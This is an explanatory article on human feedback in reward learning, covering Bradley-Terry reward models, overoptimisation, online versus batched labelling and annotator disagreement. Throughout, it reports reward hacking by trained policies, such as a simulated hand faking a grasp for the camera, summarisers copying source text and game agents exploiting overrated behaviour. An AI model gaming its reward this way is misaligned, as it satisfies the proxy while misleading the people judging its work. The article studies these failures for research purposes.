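# Repeated human feedback in reward learning: robustness, noisy labels and disagreeing annotators

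## Learning a reward function from human judgements

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought higher rewards. For much of what people want from an AI system, nobody can write down the reward function, the rule that produces this number. A program can score a game of chess, for example, but not the helpfulness of an answer about a tenancy dispute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead judge samples of the system's behaviour, and developers fit a reward function to those judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes uses of the method in robotics, games and image generation. RLHF is best known for training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants.

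In principle, a person could assign every reward directly, but training produces far too many responses for that. Instead, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the judgements of human annotators and supplies rewards in their place. The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns a prompt or situation into a response or action. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general procedure as a loop in which developers put questions to annotators, refit the reward model to the answers, and train the policy against it. Each pass through the loop is a round. Developers can stop after one round or run several, collecting fresh judgements on what the policy has since learned to do. Running several rounds in this way is called iterated reward learning.

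### From a judgement to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. This choice is recorded as the label for the comparison, without the annotator's reason or how strong the preference was. Developers accept this because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one or to give scores that stay consistent from day to day.

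Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward r that nobody observes, and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

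If the Ramaphosa answer has a reward 1 higher than the Zuma answer, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so comparisons can only reveal differences between rewards. A score of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

The formula assumes that annotators are inconsistent. At a reward gap of 1, for example, they pick the worse response 27% of the time. This inconsistency is useful because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, how often the worse response wins indicates the size of the gap, whereas an annotator who never made mistakes would reveal only which response is better.

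Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. The table gives this loss for a few gaps.

| Gap in reward | Chance of preferring the higher-reward response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label is reversed |
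| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

At a reward gap of 3, the loss on a reversed label is about sixty times the loss on a correct one. So if the rewards were already right, fitting would adjust them most in response to the labels most likely to be wrong. Much of the work on noisy labels starts from this property of the loss.

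For language models, the reward model is usually also a language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. If they trained only this new layer, the fit would be a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. For robots and games, the annotator compares two short clips of behaviour, and a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps.

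### From a score to a trained policy

The policy now trains on the reward model's scores, with a restraint. The standard objective is the average score minus a penalty:

average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the initial policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient τ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

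The objective has an exact solution, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/τ) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer about the South African president, and the reward gap is 1. With τ = 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time and is 0.11 nats from the starting policy. With τ = 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time and is 0.69 nats away. A weak penalty therefore turns a mild preference into near certainty, which is harmless for a factual question like this one but less so for questions on which annotators disagree.

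Real policies have far too many possible responses for an exact solution. Developers approximate it, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and changes the policy in small steps. A cruder method, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and returns the highest-scoring one. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

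Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. For the best policy under the KL penalty, the reward gap between two responses is proportional to the difference between their log probability ratios, so DPO puts those ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy with the same cross-entropy loss. Researchers have developed several corrections for noisy labels for DPO and related methods, which still assume that one reward explains all the choices.

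### Overoptimisation

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, mostly ones that an earlier policy was likely to give. Its scores are somewhat reliable for similar responses. Training then moves the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, which may be unlike any that an annotator saw. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the resulting error as dependent on the decision itself, because optimisation changes the responses and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

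*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model has three possible replies to a prompt. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, and the rare reply has so much of that feature that it scores highest. Checking the reward on ordinary samples would not reveal the problem, because the reward ranks the two common replies correctly and the third rarely appears. But optimisation multiplies each reply's probability by an exponential of its reward. The best reply starts out 24.5 times as likely as the rare one, but the two become equally likely when the difference in their rewards, divided by the penalty coefficient, reaches 3.2. Above that value, the rare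 reply is the most likely of the three.

Real cases are similar. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Length is the older example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

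Overoptimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the reward model's score but lowers the quality that the score is meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained policies on the smaller models. As training continued, the policies' gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score as d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, α represents the early gain, and β represents the damage that builds up as d grows. Larger reward models had a smaller β.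 With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance.

In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, policies trained with the penalty had the same gold score as policies trained without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tie the safe amount of optimization to the number of comparisons. They show that with M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. The intuition for the log M part is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations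 above the average. No reward model can extract more than that from the labels. The divergence a developer allows should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 0.7 nats for each doubling.

They tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-log curve explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score for their smallest reward model. The curve still fit, though slightly less closely, when they drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed a third of them. A plain logarithm fits the smallest model's results about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. They collected all their comparisons in advance from a simulated annotator, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when later comparisons use outputs from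 the updated policy.

The problem occurs with several kinds of training signal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also described DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern in RLHF, DPO and selection methods such as best-of-n. It also notes that refitting on fresh judgements slows the problem, though the gains shrink each round.

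Still, an imperfect reward does not have to produce a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount. Every score is wrong, but this does no harm because the ranking of responses stays the same. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation will select.

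### What "robust" can mean

The claim that repeated judgements make a learned reward more robust can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not be relevant to the others.

The most modest goal is for the policy trained alongside the reward model to stay good. The reward model can be wrong about nearly everything else, as long as it is right about the policy's current responses and someone corrects it before the policy learns to exploit another error.

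A stricter requirement is for the score to stay reliable under harder optimisation (more training steps, a weaker KL penalty or a larger n). *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that this depends on accuracy at the top of the range. When a simulated reward ranked the best responses in reverse order, the policy looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed at a larger one. When the reward ranked only the top tenth correctly and misjudged the rest, the policy came close to the best attainable result at moderate divergence. Average accuracy on held-out comparisons, the easiest figure for developers to obtain, may not predict either outcome.

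A learned reward may also work well for the policy it was trained with but fail to train a new one, as in 2022 work by McKinney and others that Kaufmann and colleagues cite. One plausible reason is that the annotators had corrected the reward model only in states the first policy visited, and a new policy starting from scratch visits others. The relearning test checks for this failure by freezing the learned reward, training a new policy on it and observing how that policy behaves.

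Last, one may want the reward to hold for other annotators. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for who is judging. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences, and they warn that ignoring real differences can bias the reward and leave the policy poorly matched to the people it is meant for. Even the screened annotators for OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

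### Why labels contradict each other

An agreement rate of 73% could come from careless annotators, hard questions, or people who want different things. These causes have different remedies, but they can't be distinguished from a single label.

Annotators make random slips, such as misreading an answer, pressing the wrong button or losing attention. The flip rate is the probability that the recorded label reverses the annotator's real preference. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for reversals, but mostly in close calls, whereas a slip can also reverse an obvious comparison. In their 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that annotators answered at random 10% of the time. If slips are equally likely whichever response is preferred, they shrink the apparent reward gap without changing its direction, so enough labels will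 still show which response is better. With a flip rate of 10%, a 73% preference appears as 68%, and a reward gap of 1 appears as 0.78.

More labels will not correct systematic error, because annotators share the mistake and repeat it. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people judging language models tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones, since they cannot easily check facts without outside help. In an early robotics experiment, annotators saw a simulated hand from only one camera angle, and it learned to look from that angle as though it was grasping a ball. Ten times as many labels would have taught it the same behaviour. Experiments with a gold reward model cannot detect this kind of failure, because they treat the source of the labels as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

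Genuine disagreement is a stable difference in what annotators want. Suppose 60% of them prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A single Bradley-Terry reward would score brief answers 0.41 higher, as if everyone mildly preferred them. A policy that started with even odds and trained on this reward with τ = 0.1 would then give brief answers 98% of the time, so 40% of people would usually get the answer they did not want, even though no annotator made a mistake. Some apparent disagreement is only a difference in how people read the question. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a fault in the instructions, to be fixed by improving them rather than by learning a separate reward for each person.

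Some answers don't reflect any preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer political questions on which they hold no view, then answer differently some months later. Ghafouri and colleagues found the same in PRISM, where one annotator rated an identical exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In intermediate cases, the annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever seems salient. Another annotator rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye was a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

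Such answers may not average out like random noise, because they can follow the wording of a prompt or the order of the options. They can also be skewed in one direction. In a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. This compares different groups of people, so it does not establish that inconsistency causes leniency. Still, a reward fitted to everyone's ratings alike would be more permissive than one fitted only to the more consistent annotators.

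## Asking people once or throughout training

Developers can collect a single batch of human comparisons of the starting policy's outputs, fit a reward model to it and train against that model to the end. Or they can hold back part of the labelling budget and use it for outputs from the policy as it changes during training. Researchers usually call these offline and online collection, though they use both words loosely.

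The main argument for collecting some labels later in training is that a single batch collected at the start mostly contains what the starting policy tends to produce. Suppose that this policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 responses, and that the reward model overrates it. A batch of 5,000 comparisons contains 10,000 responses, so annotators will see the bad answer about once, or about twice if the batch is doubled. But once training has raised its frequency to 10%, which takes a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats from the starting policy, about 19 of the next 100 comparisons will include it. Those 100 labels will do more to correct this error than another 5,000 on the starting policy.

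This is only an argument about what could happen. Whether fresh labels are worth the effort depends on how often reward models make such errors on the behavior the policy learns during training.

### Labelling while the policy trains

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected labels throughout training, using three processes that ran at the same time without waiting for each other. The first ran the policy in an Atari game or a robot simulator and used reinforcement learning to increase the predicted reward. The second cut pairs of short clips from recordings of these runs and sent them to an annotator. The third refitted the reward model to the annotator's choices and sent the new version to the first. The reward therefore kept changing while the policy was learning from it.

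The clips lasted one to two seconds. Annotators could pick either clip, call a tie, or say that they couldn't compare the two, in which case the system discarded the pair. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time in total. They judged less than 1% of what the policies did. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

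Labelling was heaviest at the start. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell in proportion to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of training steps so far, so after 2 million steps annotators answered half as many questions per step as at first. This schedule gave the reward model a decent start and kept some labels for situations that only a better policy would reach. On the Atari games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would have enough influence.

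To test whether the timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments but asked all the questions at the beginning. They asked a simulated annotator, which always preferred the clip with the higher true score, 700 questions on each robot task and about 5,500 on each Atari game, roughly as many as in the normal runs. They published the results as learning curves, without final scores for each game, and described only Pong in words. There, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Their explanation is that the early clips covered only some of the situations the policy later reached, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward.

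The number of labels was about the same, so this experiment isolates the effect of their timing. It is also a harsh test of a single batch, because the clips came from the start of training, when the policy could barely play. They presumably showed many lost points and few won ones, which would explain the endless rallies. A language model already writes passable answers before anyone collects a comparison, so a batch of its outputs covers more of the behavior that matters. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback in general has to be interleaved with training, which is a broad conclusion to draw from error-free simulated labels on games and robots.

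### What happens when the labels stop

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, completed a training loop with repeated feedback on nine Atari games and then reused the learned reward. The policy first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained for 500 iterations of 100,000 steps each. The reward stayed fixed within an iteration, and between iterations the annotator labelled new clips and the team updated the reward model. A full run used 6,800 labels, or about nine hours of work at the team's estimate of 750 labels an hour. Most runs used a simulated annotator that followed the game score.

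In an early relearning test, they then froze the reward model from their most successful run on each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. Unlike the single-batch model in the Pong experiment, each frozen model had the clear advantage of labels from every stage of training.

Even so, the new policy did not score significantly higher than policies trained in the normal loop in any of the nine games. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Plots of single runs on these three games show the predicted reward rising while the game score falls sharply, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. All three games are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are also rare, so many pairs of clips contain no points and end in a tie, which leaves the reward model little to learn from. Ibarz and colleagues also found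 that learned rewards matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. A policy can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment, even if the total over a long stretch is about right.

In the normal loop, the score also sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. But once the policy exploited an error in the predicted reward often enough, the exploit appeared in the clips sent for labelling, and the new labels corrected the error. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when labelling had stopped.

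Fresh labels kept the current policy good, which may be enough for a developer who only wants the policy. But they didn't produce a reward that developers could safely reuse. McKinney and others later examined this difference directly.

Fresh labels also have to be good. Ibarz and colleagues ran experiments in which human contractors labelled new clips about every six hours. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, policies trained on these labels did clearly worse than policies trained on simulated labels. Random mistakes explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge, but the contractors also judged clips by criteria that differed from the game's score, and more labels from the same people would not have fixed that. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't penalise, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared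 more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit on the restart.

### Language models and the move to batches

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared the two schedules with real annotators in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage of fiction, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive one. The other two were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Annotators picked the best of four outputs.

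In the offline runs, every label was on outputs of the original model. In the online runs, the number of labels required before training episode n was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

where N₀ is the number collected before training and N is the total. Halfway through the 2 million episodes, annotators had therefore supplied three quarters of the later labels. If they fell behind, training paused. The system retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time from the original language model and on all the labels so far.

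On the style tasks, the schedule made little difference. With 5,000 labels each, the offline policy won 50% of comparisons against the online one for cheerfulness and 48% for description. Policies trained on 5,000 and 20,000 offline labels were also about equally good. These policies had moved 6 to 10 nats from the original model, so moving that far does not by itself make fresh labels necessary. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the tasks need very little data, and point out that language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples.

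The results for summarization were different. The table shows the share of 1,024 articles on which annotators preferred the policy trained on 60,000 online labels to each of three other policies.

| 60,000 online labels against | Reddit posts | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |
| 30,000 online labels | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000 online labels | 79% | 47% |

Fresh labels won on both datasets when the total number of labels was the same. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts instead of 64%.) But the other rows are a reason for caution. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label policy lost to the one with half as many labels, and on news articles it lost to the one with a quarter as many. Extra labels are unlikely to have done this much harm. More probably, two training runs with the same settings can differ enough to turn an even contest into 60–40,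 and a 65–35 win is not much bigger. Luck is a less likely explanation because the advantage appeared on both datasets, but it's still possible.

Results were also mixed on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. On news articles, the online policy averaged 28.7 and the offline one 25.6. The online policy with only 15,000 labels also beat the offline one, scoring 29.6. On Reddit posts, the online policy scored 11.2 and the offline one 11.1. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the gap on news articles might be largely noise, because they could not afford to repeat runs with human labels.

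A bigger problem was that the online policies had learned to copy. They took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred the policies' summaries to the human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, though they liked a program that copied the first three sentences even better. Copied text is accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy without mentioning copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some annotators looked for copied text as a quick way to check a summary. On Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the annotators' choice among four summaries only 46% of the time, whereas they agreed with each other about 60% of the time on two of the tasks. The annotators who had trained the policies also judged the comparison between online and offline labels, so the 64% and 65% measure how well each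 policy satisfied those annotators, which may not be the same as how well it summarised.

Ziegler and colleagues said they missed the copying partly because online collection made it hard to check the labels. By the time they identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's work, and they often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished. The software was also a burden, because a bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training stopped all three. They often had to switch back to offline training for a while to find the cause.

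Ziegler and colleagues proposed to work in batches instead. The reward model would stay frozen while the policy trained, and annotators would label the next batch only when training had finished. This is iterated reward learning with long rounds, and it leaves time to inspect each batch before training on it. They cited an earlier dialogue study in which simulated batched and online training performed about equally well.

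A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) adopted the plan in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They called this the offline setting, although they alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far, and the comparisons included summaries from the current policy. A result labelled "offline" may therefore come from repeated rounds of feedback. The rounds also weren't uniform, because the team kept changing its procedures during the project.

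Collecting labels in batches made it much easier for the researchers to supervise annotators closely, because nobody needed the labels within hours. They trained annotators with detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Annotators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The 77% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 46%, because annotators now chose between two summaries instead of four. The effect of batching also can't be separated from that of closer supervision, since both began at the same time.

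Stiennon and colleagues also measured how far a policy can be trained against one fitted reward model before its summaries get worse. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model with a range of KL penalties, and asked annotators to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually higher predicted scores went with lower human preference. Gao and colleagues later traced this rise and fall in detail, using a gold reward model instead of human judges. A developer can therefore train only so much on one batch of labels before having to stop or collect more.

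### Two rounds with people in a simulated house

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) ran two separate rounds of feedback with real people. Their policy, first trained to imitate human players, controlled a character in a simulated 3D playhouse, where a person gave it instructions or asked it questions. Two conversations in different rooms about different tasks are hard to compare, so annotators watched one recording at a time and marked moments where the character made progress or a mistake. Each mark counts as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode, so the Bradley-Terry formula still applies.

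Both rounds used a single task, building a tower. People first asked the imitation-trained policy to build towers in 55,000 episodes. Annotators marked the recordings, and the team fitted a reward model and used it to train a policy. People then gave the improved policy the same kind of instructions in another 66,000 episodes. The team refitted the reward model to all 121,000 episodes and trained a second policy. Human judges scored each policy on a set of test scenarios. The policy improved with each round, and after the second it scored higher than human players. Abramson and colleagues show the gain from each round in a chart but do not state the figures.

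They trained the second policy from the imitation-trained starting point, not from the first round's policy. This may be safer, because a policy that starts over under the corrected reward hasn't learned any bad habits that the earlier reward model briefly rewarded. In the loop used by Christiano and colleagues, one policy keeps training throughout, so later labels have to train such habits out. But starting over means repeating all of policy training in each round.

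Abramson and colleagues say that a learned reward is useful only near the current policy, so developers have to keep collecting annotations as training proceeds. They did not claim that two rounds had produced a reliable reward.

### Fresh labels or simply more labels

The second tower-building policy had two advantages over the first. Its reward model had seen the first policy's mistakes, and it had trained on more than twice as many episodes. Either could explain the improvement. To separate them, the team would have needed a third policy, whose reward model had trained on 121,000 episodes of the imitation-trained policy alone. Most reports of gains from another round have this problem, because another round nearly always means more labels. (Wolf and others have studied four rounds under controlled conditions.)

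Collecting more labels seems to help fairly little by itself. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons, between 8,000 and 64,000, raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by 1.8. Similarly, in Aouad and colleagues' result on safe divergence, each doubling of a batch justifies only about 0.7 nats of further divergence. Neither study tested fresh labels. But if more of the same labels helps so slowly, a large gain from a second round is probably due partly to where the new labels came from.

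Experiments that held the total number of labels fixed give more direct evidence. Collecting fresh labels during training helped with Pong and apparently with summaries, but not with style.

However, fresh labels become noisier as a policy improves, because its outputs become more alike and annotators find them harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators pick the better of two responses only 55% of the time when the reward gap is 0.2. Ziegler and colleagues noted this difficulty, since they trained their reward model on groups of outputs from a single policy. Stiennon and colleagues avoided some of it by mixing outputs from the current policy with outputs from the original model, human-written summaries and other baselines. Even so, their reward models agreed with annotators only 62% of the time on pairs in which both summaries came from trained policies.

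Recent work on language models mostly favours online training. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, summarises a comparison of online and offline training by Tang and others, which used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO, for both. Policies trained online won more head-to-head comparisons. Policies trained offline were better at identifying which of two given responses was preferred, but wrote worse responses. Neither larger models nor a different loss function closed the gap. The survey attributes the online advantage to training data that better covers what the current policy produces. It suggests that developers could get some of the benefit by updating offline datasets with newer outputs, which is close to working in batches.

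*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) combines the two schedules. Its method starts with offline comparisons and then collects more online. The rationale is that offline data is plentiful but well-chosen online questions are more informative. The method did better than offline DPO and IPO in two benchmark environments. Unless all the methods received the same number of labels, though, this comparison can't separate the effect of when labels are collected from the effect of how many there are. The method also benefited from information about how competent the offline rater was, so the value of an old batch depends partly on what developers know about the people who labelled it.

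The survey's summary doesn't mention whether people or a model supplied the preferences in the comparison by Tang and others. A model can label a million fresh outputs overnight, without the fatigue or shifting standards of human labellers, so a result based on its labels shows what fresh judgements could achieve if they were easy to collect. The summarisation experiment of Ziegler and colleagues is old and noisy, but it remains important because people certainly gave its labels.

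### The case for a single batch

For the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that one run needed about $25 of computing and that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Three years later, the largest summarisation policy took about 320 GPU-days to train, and its labels took thousands of hours. Another round repeats both the training and the labelling. In the playhouse, at the usual five minutes an episode, the second round alone would have needed about 5,500 hours of play before annotation began.

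Collecting labels during training also makes the result depend on when people work. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues signed up for time slots but labelled at uneven rates, and one robot's progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the schedule. On the Atari games, human labels often did only as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues list uneven labelling as a possible cause, alongside mistakes and differences between contractors, because labels given in a burst can all fall within a narrow stretch of the policy's behaviour. When annotators label a batch that is already complete, their pace doesn't affect what it contains.

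A fixed batch is also easier to share and check. Stiennon and colleagues released their 64,832 comparisons, so anyone can fit a different reward model to them and see what changes. Repeating an online experiment means hiring annotators again, and they will judge different outputs because changing the method changes the policy that produces them. If method A beats method B online, a researcher can't easily tell whether A learned better or happened to ask about more useful examples. A fixed batch also makes debugging easier, because a developer can keep the labels the same and vary one part at a time.

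Probably the weakest objection to collecting fresh labels during training is that the reward keeps changing. Refitting changes the scores that the policy is learning to maximise, including their scale. To handle this, Christiano and colleagues normalised the scores, chose training algorithms that tolerate a changing reward, and on the robot tasks adjusted a setting that keeps the policy exploring. If a changing reward did serious harm, policies trained on Ibarz and colleagues' frozen rewards should have done better than those in the normal loop, but they did not do significantly better in any game. Working in batches also removes most of the problem, because the reward stays fixed throughout each round.

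The shortfall of offline training may not be permanent. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges recent results favouring online training but argues that offline methods deserve further work, particularly those that go beyond the original DPO.

A single batch therefore makes most sense when the starting policy already produces both good and bad examples of what matters, when a reward model can learn the distinction from a few thousand labels, and when training will stop early. In 2019, the task of writing cheerful prose met these conditions, and summarising apparently did not. Developers often can't tell in advance whether their task does, but they can find out without a full second round of labelling. In their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed annotators two outputs from the original model alongside two from the current policy, which gave a running estimate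 of how often the current policy was better. A developer with a single batch could do the same at a few points in training. Four hundred two-way comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within about 5 percentage points. If the win rate falls while the predicted reward is still rising, further training on that batch's labels is no longer helping, and the developer can add the new comparisons to the next batch.

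## Finding out why labels disagree

Every batch of labels contains contradictions. A developer should find out whether they come from slips, systematic errors or genuine disagreement before fitting a reward model to the batch, because it is harder to find out afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, fitted ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models to two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. They then tested whether a small predicted reward gap identified the pairs on which annotators had strong and opposite preferences. This method did slightly worse than random guessing, because the models predicted gaps as large for divisive pairs as for uncontroversial ones.

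### What agreement rates measure

The obvious check is to give several people the same pairs and count how often they agree. Zhang and colleagues used two datasets that allow this. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a smaller test, in which outside annotators and in-house annotators who had several rounds of training judged the same 209 pairs. The table lists these results with some older ones.

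| Judgements | Between | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four Reddit summaries | Annotators and researchers | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two summaries | Annotators and researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two summaries | Researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT responses | Annotators | about 73% |
| 209 mixed pairs, ties allowed | In-house and outside annotators | 70% |
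| MultiPref | Annotators | weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Annotators | weighted kappa 0.39 |

These figures are hard to compare, partly because guessing would produce 25% agreement on the best of four summaries and 50% on the better of two. Ties also affect the comparison. On the 209 pairs, the two groups picked opposite winners only 4.5% of the time, and in another 25.5% of cases one group picked a winner while the other called a tie.

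Chance-corrected measures deal with guessing. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how often two labels on the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than shuffled labels would show. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. For ratings on a scale, it can count large differences more heavily than small ones.

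When the two responses in each comparison are shown in random order, annotators choose each position about half the time, so they would disagree by chance about 50% of the time. Alpha is then twice the agreement rate minus one, so InstructGPT's 73% agreement gives an alpha of 0.46.

The correction matters much more when one label is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, one of them hateful. One annotator finds it and the other marks every post as harmless. They agree on 99% of posts, but their Cohen's kappa is 0 because they would be expected to agree that often by chance. (Kappa is closely related to alpha, but it calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. The weighted version in the table penalises large disagreements more.) Developers who ask annotators to flag rare harmful outputs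 should therefore ignore raw agreement.

Low average agreement can also be due to a single annotator. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), which used labels on text instead of comparisons, exact agreement among three annotators fell from 62% to 39% when a newcomer joined. Comparing annotators two at a time traced the drop to the newcomer, who marked 67% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30% and 25%. The sample was small, and these figures aren't enough to tell whether the newcomer was careless, had misread the instructions or had a lower threshold for stigma.

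### Two explanations for one agreement rate

Suppose two annotators agree on 75% of pairs. Perhaps they want the same thing but make independent mistakes. They then agree when both labels are right or both are wrong, so with a flip rate of e:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

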